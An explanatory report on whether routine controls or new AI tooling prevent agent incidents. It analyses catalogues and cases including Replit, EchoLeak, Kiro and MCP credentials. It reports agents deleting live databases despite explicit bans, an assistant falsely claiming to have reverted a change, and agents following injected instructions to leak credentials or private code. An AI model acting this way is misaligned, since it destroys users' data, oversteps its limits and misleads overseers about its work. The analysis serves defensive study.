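# Which practices prevent most AI deployment incidents: routine controls or new tooling

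## What the question asks and how prevention is counted

An AI deployment incident is an event in which an AI system, in use or under test, causes or helps to cause harm to somebody. Engineers and researchers disagree about whether to prevent these incidents with safeguards used for decades in software and safety engineering or with tools built specially for AI. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period during which nobody may change the live system, but the agent deleted the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that this erased data on more than 1,200 executives, which Lemkin later recovered.

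As far as anyone can tell from outside, those records would have survived if any one of three conditions had been absent. First, by SaaStr's own account, the model made a mistake, running destructive commands after some database queries came back empty. Second, the agent could reach live data because development and production shared a single database. Third, nothing blocked the commands from taking effect. Lemkin had repeatedly forbidden changes, but Replit's platform could not enforce the ban. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 agent-related events, notes that the agent issued its commands without approval for each one.

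### Terms

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as any event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes this widely used definition in full. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, is less strict. Its editors invite people to submit an event whenever they are in doubt, and their examples range from a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian to a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash.

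The most important distinction for prevention is between harm and the possibility of harm. An AI incident must have harmed a real party. A demonstrated attack is a failure that researchers showed to be possible on a real product, without documented harm to anyone. EchoLeak is the standard example. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data without the user clicking on anything in the email. Kumar and colleagues classify EchoLeak as demonstrated because no source documents harm to a customer, and they classify the Replit deletion as realized harm.

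An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. The tools may include a command line, a mailbox, a browser or a payment account. Many AI incidents involve no agent, but access and approval matter more with agents because they take actions instead of only producing text for a person to read.

A routine control is a safeguard that was standard in software, security or safety engineering before language models. Four recur in reviews of AI failures. Input handling means checking, limiting and separating what enters a system, including installed components, before the system acts on it. Least privilege, or scoped permissions, means giving a program only the access its current task needs. A tested safeguard is one that someone has shown to work under its intended conditions before relying on it. Redundancy means having a second, separate way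 to prevent or undo harm if the first fails, such as a backup.

New tooling covers safeguards built for AI systems. Some detect prompt injection, which is text from an untrusted source that a language model follows as if it were an instruction. Monitor models read another model's actions or reasoning and flag or stop suspect ones. Information-flow tracking for agents records where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that would send it somewhere it isn't allowed to go.

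### Sorting safeguards into routine and new

Most practices can be classed as routine controls or new tooling by whether they existed, in substance, before language models. The product's name and date do not matter. For example, keeping production credentials in an account that the agent cannot use is a routine control, even if the agent is new.

A sandbox for agents is a borderline case that counts as a routine control. It is a closed environment that limits which files, machines and networks a program can reach, and it works the same way whatever program runs inside it. Security analysts were running suspect software in sandboxes long before anyone put a language model in one.

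An automated approval classifier is harder to categorize. It is a model that reads each action an agent proposes and decides whether the action may go ahead without a person's consent. Requiring approval and keeping a fixed list of permitted commands are both old practices. But the classifier has to judge whether a command, in its context, fits what the user wanted, and no earlier software could do that for free-form requests. The approval requirement is therefore a routine control and the classifier is new tooling, so an evaluation that credits everything they prevent to one category biases its answer toward that category.

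Information-flow tracking is the hardest practice to classify without dispute. Security engineers have long marked untrusted data and tracked it through programs. The practice counts as new tooling here because tracking data through a language model, which blends everything it reads into one output, required a new design. Someone who gave more weight to the technique's origins than to its redesign would call it routine, and some of the better experimental results would then count as results for routine controls.

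### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

Counterfactual counting asks, for each incident, whether it would still have happened if a given safeguard had been in place and everything else had stayed the same. It relies on the concept of a cause, which *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines as a condition that was necessary for an event at the moment it occurred, given that other conditions are fixed. A complete set of such conditions, with nothing superfluous in it, is a "sufficient cause". If an incident needs conditions A, B and C, removing any one of them prevents it, so three safeguards that each remove a different condition can each be given full credit for preventing the same incident.

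Rothman and Greenland use a light switch to illustrate how people overlook this. Most of us call the switch the cause of the light because it acts last, and forget the wiring and the bulb until one of them fails. In an incident like Replit's, the agent's bad command corresponds to the switch and the shared database to the wiring. Some catalogues label causes in the same way. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects reports of agent failures, rebuilds many of them offline, and gives each incident one root cause. Where a report names several, it uses the one closest to the agent's decision. That rule is workable for sorting incidents but would be a poor guide to which safeguard to buy.

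In a hypothetical set of ten incidents, one team of reviewers concludes that routine controls would have stopped eight, and another concludes that a better model would have stopped seven. These shares, 80% and 70%, add up to 150% without either team being wrong, because some incidents are in both groups. Since eight plus seven is five more than ten, at least five incidents must be in both, and as many as seven could be.

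| Either measure would suffice | Only routine controls would stop it | Only a better model would stop it | Neither would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

In both rows, a better model would have prevented 70% of the incidents. But for an organisation that already runs the routine controls, it prevents two more incidents in the top row and none in the bottom row.

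The most common error is the opposite one, assuming that if one practice would prevent a large share of incidents, others can prevent only the remainder. Rothman and Greenland describe a 1970s paper by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health, which proposed that occupational exposures might account for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that far less than 40% was left over. The objection fails because a single case can have several causes, so the sum of the percentages has no upper limit. In Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical example, people who both smoke and drink get head and neck cancer at a rate of 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. The rate would be 3 if they did not smoke and 4 if they did not drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 (67%), in the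 same group of people. Likewise, even if routine controls would stop 80% of AI incidents, new tools could still prevent more than 20%, because some incidents could be stopped by either.

Measurements on agents also show this kind of overlap. Wang and colleagues took 208 simulated sessions in which an agent had caused harm, went back to the first harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again with one thing changed, for instance by adding a warning or removing the user's request for the step. They counted a change as pointing to a cause if it at least halved the harm and a neutral note of the same length did not. This explained 118 sessions. The counts for the seven kinds of cause add up to 207, about 175% of the sessions explained, because 62 sessions had several causes. The changes altered only what the model read, not what it was able to do, so any overlap between a model's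 errors and its excess permissions would be additional.

Epidemiologists have methods that make the shares add up to 100%. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this with "causal pie weights", which credit whole classes of combined causes. These weights are of limited help in choosing a safeguard, because a safeguard usually removes one component of a combination and leaves the rest in place.

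### The estimate that would answer the question

Counting incidents as "preventable" has another weakness: it treats a control as either stopping an incident or not, and real controls work some of the time. The more useful quantity is the share of all incidents that a control would prevent,

P = s₁e₁ + s₂e₂ + … + sₙeₙ

where s is the share of incidents that come from a given cause and e is the control's effectiveness against that cause, meaning the fraction of those incidents that it stops. The shares have to sum to one, so each incident goes into one class only. Where several conditions were necessary, the class is best defined by the combination. Public health has a close relative in the "potential impact fraction", which *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* sets out for smoking in Canada: the proportional fall in disease if exposure moved from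 its present level to some other level, which need not be zero.

In an invented example of how the formula works, excess access causes half of all incidents, malicious text causes 30%, and wrong answers that people believed cause 20%. Scoped permissions stop 80% of the first group and none of the third. They also stop 40% of the second, because an agent that obeys an attacker can do less damage if it has less access. In total, they prevent 52% of incidents (0.40 + 0.12). An injection detector that stops 70% of the malicious-text cases and nothing else prevents 21%. If malicious text instead causes 70% of incidents and excess access 10%, and each control is as effective against each group as before, scoped permissions prevent 36% and the detector prevents 49%.

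Prompt injection accounts for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks in Wang and colleagues' collection, but only 2 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, so the choice of events to count can greatly change its share. Totals for two controls also cannot simply be added, because two safeguards that catch the same cases prevent few more incidents than one would. Their combined effectiveness has to be measured separately.

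Incident databases can supply the shares, but they hold only what became public, which is often too little to establish a cause. Ezell and colleagues point out that public records usually lack an agent's activity logs and reasoning, and that even for EchoLeak an outsider can only list possible factors. Wang and colleagues checked the 253 records they collected against better sources and had to correct 76 of them.

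Kumar and colleagues found no information on how controls had performed for 390 of their 487 records. They rule out using the catalogue to estimate what controls achieve, even though their employer sells agent-security products. Filling in the missing information would not fully solve the problem, because controls that work seldom make the news. If a confirmation step, which requires a person to approve an action, stops 95 out of 100 dangerous commands, a database will contain at most the five that got through, so it will record only the step's failures.

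Experiments can fill that gap. Wang and colleagues treat an incident report as a causal claim and test it by running a model in two copies of the same environment, one with the hazard that the report names and one without it. In their notation the effect is

τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

where h is the harm, H is the hazard, and "do" marks that the experimenter sets the condition instead of waiting to observe it. In their rebuilt version of the Replit case, current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions when the tests shared the production database, and in none of 15 matched comparison runs, where the tests had a temporary one. That supports the shared database as a cause. To get a control's effectiveness, the experimenter leaves the hazard in, adds the control and measures how far the harm rate falls. What comes out is effectiveness in a simulation, and a company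 whose staff share passwords or approve everything unread will get less.

### The two positions

One side holds that known controls, properly applied, would stop most of the harm. Its best evidence is that 62 of the 72 real-harm incidents Wang and colleagues studied involved no attacker. The agent was doing its assigned task and ran into a hazard such as a live database or a long inbox, so an injection detector would not have helped. Routine controls also do not depend on anyone understanding the model. An account without access to production data cannot delete it, whatever the reason for the command. The weakness of this position is the phrase "properly applied". If a control only counts as properly applied when it works, the claim is true by definition. Many of the organisations that suffered these incidents had the controls available and did not use them, so a fair test has to assess the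 controls as ordinary teams run them.

The other side holds that AI undercuts the assumptions behind those controls, so new tools are necessary. Input checking depends on a program being able to tell data from commands, but a language model receives both as text. Testing depends on software that passed today doing the same tomorrow, but a model's decision can change from one run to the next. Least privilege depends on somebody knowing in advance what access a task needs, but people want agents largely for tasks they have not spelled out. This view has experimental support too. In the rebuilt incidents, checks that matched the form of an action often failed once an attacker changed the form, while tracking where data came from mostly still worked. Defenders of routine controls can reply that a weakened assumption makes a control weaker but not useless, and that a narrow credential never depended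 on telling data from commands. That reply is strong for an agent with one narrow job, but much weaker for an assistant that has to read strangers' email and also needs permission to send replies.

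## What incident databases show about causes

The share of incidents attributed to each cause varies widely across public databases because their maintainers collect and count different things. The databases also record very little about which safeguard was missing.

### How cases get into the databases

Most of the general databases depend on the news. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, and a leaderboard encourages submissions. By March 2026 it held 1,366 incidents drawn from 5,499 reports (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026, *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*). The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor follows news media in near real time and groups articles about the same event. Editors compile AIAAIC, a repository of AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies, by hand from public sources, and they include events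 that could have caused harm but did not. The AI Incident Tracker, run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applies new labels to the AI Incident Database's cases, so a trend that appears in both should count as one piece of evidence.

Journalists can usually find out what happened and who was harmed, but details of the system's access rights stay inside the company. The AI Incident Database has a similar gap. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly every case in it lists a title, a description, a date, an alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the system involved. The fields for the cause of failure are part of optional classification schemes, and most records lack them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that no scheme covers the whole database.

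Even full coverage would leave out important details about causes. MIT's tracker classifies causes by whether a person or an AI system acted, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Someone could fill in all three for the Replit deletion (AI system, unintentional, after deployment) without learning that development and production shared a database.

According to Ezell and colleagues, an investigator looking for a missing safeguard needs activity logs, documentation of the system, access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Public records usually lack the logs, and developers and deployers hold nearly all of the rest. Official reporting forms may bring some of it out, though slowly. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's template opens with broad questions about what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the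 definitive root cause to a final report.

Other high-risk industries also collect reports of near misses, in which harm almost happened. These reports help researchers study prevention because a near miss often shows a safeguard that worked. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI. Even a good one would not show how often events occur. Kumar and colleagues note that NASA warns of this limit in its own voluntary reporting system for aviation.

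### Harm beyond the deployer's controls

A large share of the incidents in these databases do not involve an organisation losing control of its own AI system. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) assembled the largest collection so far in *RiskNet*. They used keyword filters and language models to pick out 264,776 reports of concrete events from about 683 million news items, then grouped the reports into 54,386 incidents. The most common label was a lack of capability or robustness (19.78%), followed by cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18.16%); fraud, scams and targeted manipulation (11.75%); and false or misleading information (11.08%). The last three add up to 41%.

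A swindler who clones a voice with a paid tool is using the access he bought, and the tool works as designed. To stop him with narrower permissions, the provider would have to refuse him as a customer, and it seldom knows in advance who he is. A routine control can still prevent the loss, for instance if a bank calls back before making a large transfer, but the bank has to run that control. The provider can try to recognise and refuse such requests, but this usually takes a model trained for the purpose, which counts as new tooling.

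Misleading information is a more mixed category. It includes AI-generated propaganda, which the deployer's access rights do not affect, and a chatbot that misstates its company's refund rules, an error that someone could have caught by testing it.

The 41% is a rough figure. One incident can have several labels, so if the percentages are shares of incidents, the share with at least one of the three labels could be anywhere from 18% (if they overlap completely) to 41% (if they never do). The model that assigned these labels scored 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The incident count is probably too high, since the grouping software turned 351 known incidents into 476 groups in a test. About two thirds of the event reports came from one commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI.

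Even so, the range affects how effective routine controls would have to be for deployers to prevent most AI incidents. To prevent half of the total, the controls would have to stop about 85% of the incidents within deployers' reach if 41% are out of reach, or 61% if only 18% are.

### Two catalogues of agent incidents

For AI agents, the records are better. Wang and colleagues checked their reports against sources that include companies' post-incident reviews and victims' accounts, and only 29 of their 199 eligible incidents rest on news alone. An incident was eligible only if it involved an action that the agent itself chose. Of the 199, 72 involved real-world harm, 89 are demonstrated attacks, 28 come from AI companies' own evaluations, and 10 come from reports about attack campaigns.

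Language models from two companies labelled the root causes, and a third settled their disagreements.

| Root cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction (prompt injection) | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | 8 | 7 |
| Untrusted component and other causes | 30 | 9 |

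"Wrong target" means that the agent acted on the wrong environment, file path, recipient or amount. "Unchecked authority" means that it took a high-impact action that would have required a confirmation, a limit or a narrower scope in a human process. These two ordinary causes account for 44 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm (61%), but only 52 of all 199 incidents (26%). Prompt injection accounts for 3% of the incidents with real-world harm and 41% of the whole catalogue. Somebody who set priorities by real-world harm alone would therefore start with credentials and confirmation steps, whereas the full list would lead them to buy an injection detector first.

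Much of this contrast comes from the 89 demonstrated attacks, 88 of which involve an adversary. Security researchers look for ways to attack products, and few would publish a demonstration of an agent deleting a database unprovoked. Each attack still shows a weakness in a product that people were using, and a company would be unwise to wait for a victim before fixing it. But the demonstrations don't show how often anyone carries out such attacks.

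The 61% also depends on how the incidents were labeled. When Wang and colleagues had a model relabel the 72 harmful incidents without seeing the earlier labels, the root cause matched in 55 of them. Even if all 17 disputed incidents were wrongly counted among the 44, the two causes would still account for 27 of 72, or 38%.

The label "unchecked authority" by definition means a routine control was missing, so its 21 cases count in favor of routine controls partly because of how the label is worded. The label "wrong target" describes only what the agent did. In one such case, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran a command that removed the production systems of DataTalks.Club. Separate credentials, an approval step, or a model that correctly identified the environment it was working in might have prevented that.

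Kumar and colleagues' registry of 487 records gives only qualified support to the claim that most harm needs no attacker. It has 92 safety failures that no adversary triggered, and 87 of them did real harm. Another 285 records are researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, with real harm in only 5. But a generative AI system itself took the harmful action in only 38 of the 92 safety failures. Another 44 involve systems without generative AI, mostly physical machines, and in the remaining 10 the system did not act itself.

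A fair comparison with Wang and colleagues' catalogue includes only the registry's generative systems that acted, which leaves 81 records with real harm. Of these, 34 (42%) were not triggered by an adversary, while 44 belong to the registry's class of attacks and attempted attacks seen in the wild. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 incidents (86%). Two careful catalogues of agent incidents, published in the same year, therefore differ on whether attackers cause most of the harm.

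Their rules for inclusion probably explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues leave out incidents in which the owner deliberately set the agent to do harm, and their catalogue starts in 2025. Kumar and colleagues go back to 2022 and have a category for misuse. If so, "most harm involves no attacker" holds only when the count is limited to agents that work for honest owners. An organisation deciding how to protect its own agents should care more about that group, but a regulator concerned with all the harm agents do also has to consider criminals' agents.

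Neither catalogue can show how well controls work, and Kumar and colleagues warn of this limit in their own registry. When a source does not describe how a control performed, they treat that information as missing, because the source may omit a safeguard that existed.

Among generative systems in the registry that took actions, real harm occurred in 8% of the records where a person had to approve consequential actions and in 54% of those with fully autonomous systems. Most of this difference came from how the cases became public, so it is not strong evidence for confirmation steps. Of the 25 records with an approval step, 23 are researchers' disclosures or demonstrations, which almost never involve real harm whatever the system. When Kumar and colleagues gave every group in the full catalogue the same mix of record types, the shares became 41% with approval and 45% for full autonomy.

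A few prolific publishers also have a large influence on the figures. A single security researcher's website supplied 75 of the 336 records of generative systems that acted. Excluding that website raises the share of records with real harm from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

### Expert opinion against incident counts

OWASP, a community of security practitioners, publishes a widely used ranking of the risks in applications built on language models. Prompt injection has long topped the ranking. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) checked a vote of about 29 practitioners against public records. Both help lead the OWASP project, but their analysis is not an official release. Three language models sorted 6,639 records into 20 candidate risks or marked them as out of scope. A statistical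 model then corrected the counts for the language models' known errors.

The practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it ranked about twelfth by incident counts, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. Misinformation ranked thirteenth in the vote and second by incident counts. Lambros and Wilson measured overall agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They got 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so the two rankings may agree no better than chance.

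Practitioners may overrate prompt injection because it is novel and researchers publish so much about it. Its near absence from the harmful incidents Wang and colleagues studied is consistent with this. Lambros and Wilson prefer the explanation that companies actively defend against prompt injection, so the public record contains only the attacks that got through.

Their own data are a poor test of either. Of the 6,639 records, 6,297 (95%) come from databases of software vulnerabilities, which list flaws whether or not anybody has exploited them. These records resemble demonstrated attacks more than incidents with real harm, so prompt injection's low rank among them cannot show that defences are stopping attacks in the field. The rank may be low only because the databases list defects in particular products, which vendors can often fix with an update, whereas a model's tendency to follow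 instructions in whatever it reads is hard to assign to one version of one product.

Under-reporting could also hide real attacks. The owner of a deleted database notices within hours, but someone whose assistant has sent a document to an attacker may never find out, and a company that does find out has reasons not to disclose it. Nobody knows how many attacks go unreported. Operators' records of attempted and blocked injections, and of the number of sessions in which an attempt could have occurred, would help to decide between the two readings. Until someone publishes such records, both the low counts, which suggest a small risk, and the expert vote, which suggests a large one, are weak evidence.

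### Coding assistants and developers' own disclosures

Users' complaints avoid some of the news media's bias because editors don't select them. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 user reports of problems with 13 coding models and assistants, filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They confirmed 547 safety failures and rated 326 of them high or critical. The failures degraded systems in 411 cases, lost data in 170 and caused security breaches in 101, and some cases had more than one of these effects. Over 65% of the failures arose while the assistant was fixing bugs or setting up and configuring systems.

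In one report, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a small development dataset. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month without checking the size of the data or the price. Six months later, the developer got a bill of about $2,400 for a setup that should have cost roughly $30. There was no attack, and the agent did not exceed its permissions in the usual sense. A spending alert, which cloud customers were using long before language models, would probably have led the developer to catch the mistake in the first month.

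Another developer had told the assistant to add new code and leave existing code alone. The assistant changed a configuration file anyway, and the system would not start. It then falsely claimed to have undone the change. A write restriction on that file would have blocked the change, and a person reviewing the recorded changes could have caught the false claim. A more truthful model would also have helped. Al Hasan and Biswas recommend making failures visible as well as tightening access.

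These 547 cases cannot show that accidents outnumber attacks. Al Hasan and Biswas define operational safety as unintended harm during benign use, so their sample was bound to include few attacks. They also dropped six agent frameworks whose problem reports were mostly about interface bugs, local environment errors and other faults in the surrounding tools. That helped them study how models behave, but it removed many cases in which ordinary engineering was at fault. The severity ratings also need care, because the highest score covers irreversible harm and one of their examples is the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code, which could be reversed if someone had saved a copy.

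Developers' own disclosures are another source. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, compiled *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes happened during real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe its models' testing and behaviour, and 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. Companies anonymously supplied two further incidents. Anthropic's count is probably higher because it published more cases in enough detail to use, not because its models are more dangerous. METR notes that the public material is often too thin to interpret an incident with confidence.

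### Who gets the blame

An incident database can record a real event but attribute it to the wrong cause. Wang and colleagues found a headline reporting that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error. Anyone classifying incidents by headline would have recorded an agent failure and perhaps concluded that the broadcaster needed better controls on agents.

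Wang and colleagues made 76 corrections to their 253 records, most of them to details such as a number, a date or the name of a model. Sources contradicted only 2 records (under 1%), including the television case, and 7 remained unconfirmed. This is only partly reassuring, because the check compares a record with the best public source, which is often the company's own account. It would miss cases where a company misunderstands or misrepresents its own incident.

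Companies have an interest in where the blame falls. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a series of outages on Amazon's website and app. Several publications had linked at least one of them to changes made with the help of AI. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI, and that it was caused by what the company's own systems had allowed an engineering team to do. Amazon benefits if people accept this explanation because it sells an AI coding assistant. But the two accounts are compatible, since an AI tool may have contributed to a bad change that the company's systems should have blocked. If a database allows only one root cause per incident, one of these causes has to be left out.

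### What organisations did afterwards

*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) examines remedies rather than causes. It draws on 9,705 news articles from the AI Incident Database, the OECD monitor and AIAAIC. The researchers used a language model to extract every response mentioned in each article, and it found at least one in 6,893 articles. The model then sorted the responses into 32 categories, with up to five categories per article, which produced 23,994 labels. About 40% of the labels fell into categories that the study added to an earlier scheme, which MIT researchers had derived from published frameworks.

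The additions include product restrictions, lawsuits, fines, compensation, and "avoidance and denial", which covers organisations that reject responsibility or deny any harm. The responses extracted from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids include an apology, a statement that YouTube acts quickly when it discovers such content, and the removal of more than 50 channels. Air Canada had to refund a customer after its chatbot made an error. It also suspended the chatbot, which prevents further chatbot errors but removes the service.

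This is a useful record of how organisations react to incidents, but it doesn't show which responses prevent further ones. An article written days after an incident cannot show whether the response worked. Even a long period without incidents would prove little for any one organisation, because serious incidents are rare. If a company has a 10% chance of a certain kind of incident each year, it has a 90% chance of a year without one even if it changes nothing. Showing that a change prevents incidents would require following many organisations, some with the change and some without, and comparing how often the incident recurs.

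### Missing controls among breached organisations

The most striking figure in favour of routine controls comes from survey data in IBM's 2025 report on the cost of data breaches, which found that nearly all organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. The figure's main weakness is that it covers only organisations that had a breach. IBM also has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells security products and services, but that is no reason to dismiss it.

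Suppose that 100 of 10,000 organisations had an AI-related breach, and that 97 of those 100 lacked the controls. Whether this suggests that the controls prevent breaches depends on how common they are among the other 9,900 organisations.

| Organisations without controls | Organisations with controls | Breach rate without | Breach rate with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 4,000 | 1.6% | 0.075% |
| 9,700 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
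| 9,900 | 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The survey figure is the same in all three rows, but the breach rates differ. In the top row, organisations without controls have breaches more than twenty times as often as those with them. If the controls cause the whole difference and every organisation adopted them, the 100 breaches would fall to seven or eight. In the middle row, the controls make no difference. In the bottom row, organisations with controls have breaches three times as often, which could happen if those with the most AI systems to attack were the first to adopt controls.

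AI access controls were a recent idea in 2025, so most organisations may well have lacked them, whether or not they had a breach. The word "proper" also leaves room for hindsight, since people who have just had a breach have good reason to call their controls inadequate. Asking organisations without a breach the same question, in the same words, would show which row is most accurate. But the comparison would not isolate the effect of the controls, because organisations that restrict access carefully tend to be careful about other things too.

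## Scoped permissions and human approval

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as one of eight design principles for shared computers. They valued it mainly because it limits the damage from accidents and errors. An agent with narrow access makes as many mistakes as one with broad access, but fewer of them can damage anything valuable.

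### What an agent's access consists of

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a page in its online shop that shows the wrong delivery dates. The agent needs an account to act under. Many agents use the developer's own account, so they have all the developer's permissions, and nobody can later tell the agent's actions from the developer's. With a separate account, the company can restrict the agent or cut it off without locking out the developer.

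An agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a password, key or token. If the agent can read the credential, it can also leak it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked a colleague into running a prompt that looked like routine instructions. One step was to read a file of cloud credentials and send its contents to an outside address, which Claude did in 24 of 25 runs.

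Keeping the real credential where the agent cannot read it is safer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how the web version of Claude Code does this for Git, which developers use to store versions of their code. The agent's sandbox holds only a limited credential. A separate program outside the sandbox checks each request, for instance to confirm that the agent is changing only the branch (line of work) set up for it, and then attaches the real credential.

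A credential gives access to certain resources. To fix the delivery dates, the agent needs the shop's code and a test database with made-up orders, but not the payment account or the customers' records. If it has to look at live data, read-only access prevents it from changing anything.

Access can also be limited in time. A token that expires in an hour is of little use to someone who steals it a week later, whereas a permanent key works until somebody cancels it.

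Finally, the agent may need to take some actions that require a person's approval, such as publishing the repaired page. A confirmation step holds these until a person agrees, but it must come before the action it is meant to control. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws that let code run in Claude Code before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, opening a folder of somebody else's code could trigger the flaw, because the program read the folder's settings before asking whether to trust the folder.

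### Why a rule in a prompt is not a permission

When a user writes "do not touch the live database", the instruction becomes part of the model's input and usually makes a forbidden action less likely. The database checks only whether the credential allows the command. Anthropic's engineers similarly believe that system prompts, training and classifiers shape what an agent tends to do, while access boundaries determine what it can do.

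The difference grows with use. Suppose a written ban fails in one session out of 1,000. A single user may never see it fail, but a company that runs 1,000 independent sessions has a 63% chance of at least one violation.

Written rules are still worth having because they take almost no effort to write and can express wishes that no permission system can, such as "delete only the drafts I no longer need". But relying on one as the safeguard against an irreversible action is a mistake.

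### Replit, Kiro and the McDonald's hiring chatbot

The Replit agent had direct access to the live database, and eleven separate warnings in capital letters, by SaaStr's count, did not stop it. SaaStr accepts some blame because no one there had imagined that the preview and development versions would share a database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced changes within days. According to Fortune, they included automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode in which users can discuss changes but the agent cannot make them. None of these relies on the model following instructions more faithfully. Masad said the separation would prevent such deletions "categorically", Tom's Hardware reported. It was first released in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

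"Categorically" is accurate for the database connection that Replit supplies. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions use the address of the development database, and only the published app receives the production address. But Replit also tells users that their app may use a different database if they have added a connection themselves. A user who enters the address and password of a live database hosted elsewhere could recreate the original fault.

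The second case is a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system, and that the tool chose to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, not AI. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that the event affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region of mainland China. It also said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production.

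Amazon's account is good evidence that narrower access would have prevented the outage, since the company should know what the engineer's permissions allowed. It is weaker evidence that AI played no part. Any tool could have deleted the environment, but an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to. An outsider would need the agent's logs and some idea of how often engineers make the same choice to settle the question, and neither account supplied them. The dispute matters less for prevention than it seems to, because Amazon's remedy of requiring a second person's consent would apply whether an engineer or an AI proposed the command.

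The third case involves AI only because the product contained it. Applicants for jobs at McDonald's chat with Olivia, an AI recruiter made by Paradox.ai. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to an administrator's account for a test restaurant using "123456" as both username and password. They then found that changing the applicant number in a request opened another applicant's record, with contact details and chat history. Applicant numbers went up to about 64 million.

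Besides the password fault, the server checked that the visitor had logged in but not, for each record, that the visitor was entitled to that applicant's data. Web developers were making this mistake long before chatbots. Paradox.ai said that only the researchers had used the account and that they had viewed five applicants' details. If so, this was a demonstrated attack rather than an AI incident. The language model did not cause the problem, and an ordinary web form in its place would have exposed the same records. Including such cases in a count of AI failures raises the share that routine controls prevent, partly because AI did not cause them.

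### Credentials in tool servers

Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, sorts the credential problems of coding agents into four classes:

- *Ambient secrets.* The agent, the programs it starts and other software on the machine can all read the credential, and it works from anywhere.
- *Controls inside the agent.* The safeguard runs in the same process that it should restrain, so text that subverts the agent can also switch off the safeguard.
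- *Excessive scope.* The credential allows far more than the task needs, for far longer.
- *Missing attribution.* The service cannot tell the agent from its user, and nothing links an action to the person who authorised it.

One of Ganesan's five cases shows how excessive permissions can increase the damage from an attack. A malicious post in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. The agent held one token that covered every repository the user could reach. With a token for the public repository alone, the agent could still have been manipulated, but it would have had no access to the private repositories. Ganesan chose the five cases because they illustrate distinct mechanisms, so they do not indicate how common each class is.

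Tool servers are programs that connect an agent to services such as mail, databases or code hosting. Many follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. Of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, 88% need credentials, 53% rely on static keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth, a standard that lets a service issue limited, short-lived tokens.

The numbers come from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a study of "over 5,200" servers by the security company Astrix. On a companion page, Astrix reports that 79% of the API keys, the static keys programs use to identify themselves, reach the server through environment variables, settings that other programs in the same session can often read. Astrix has a reason to stress the problem, because it sells protection for such credentials and released its own tool alongside the study, but anyone can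 check open-source code.

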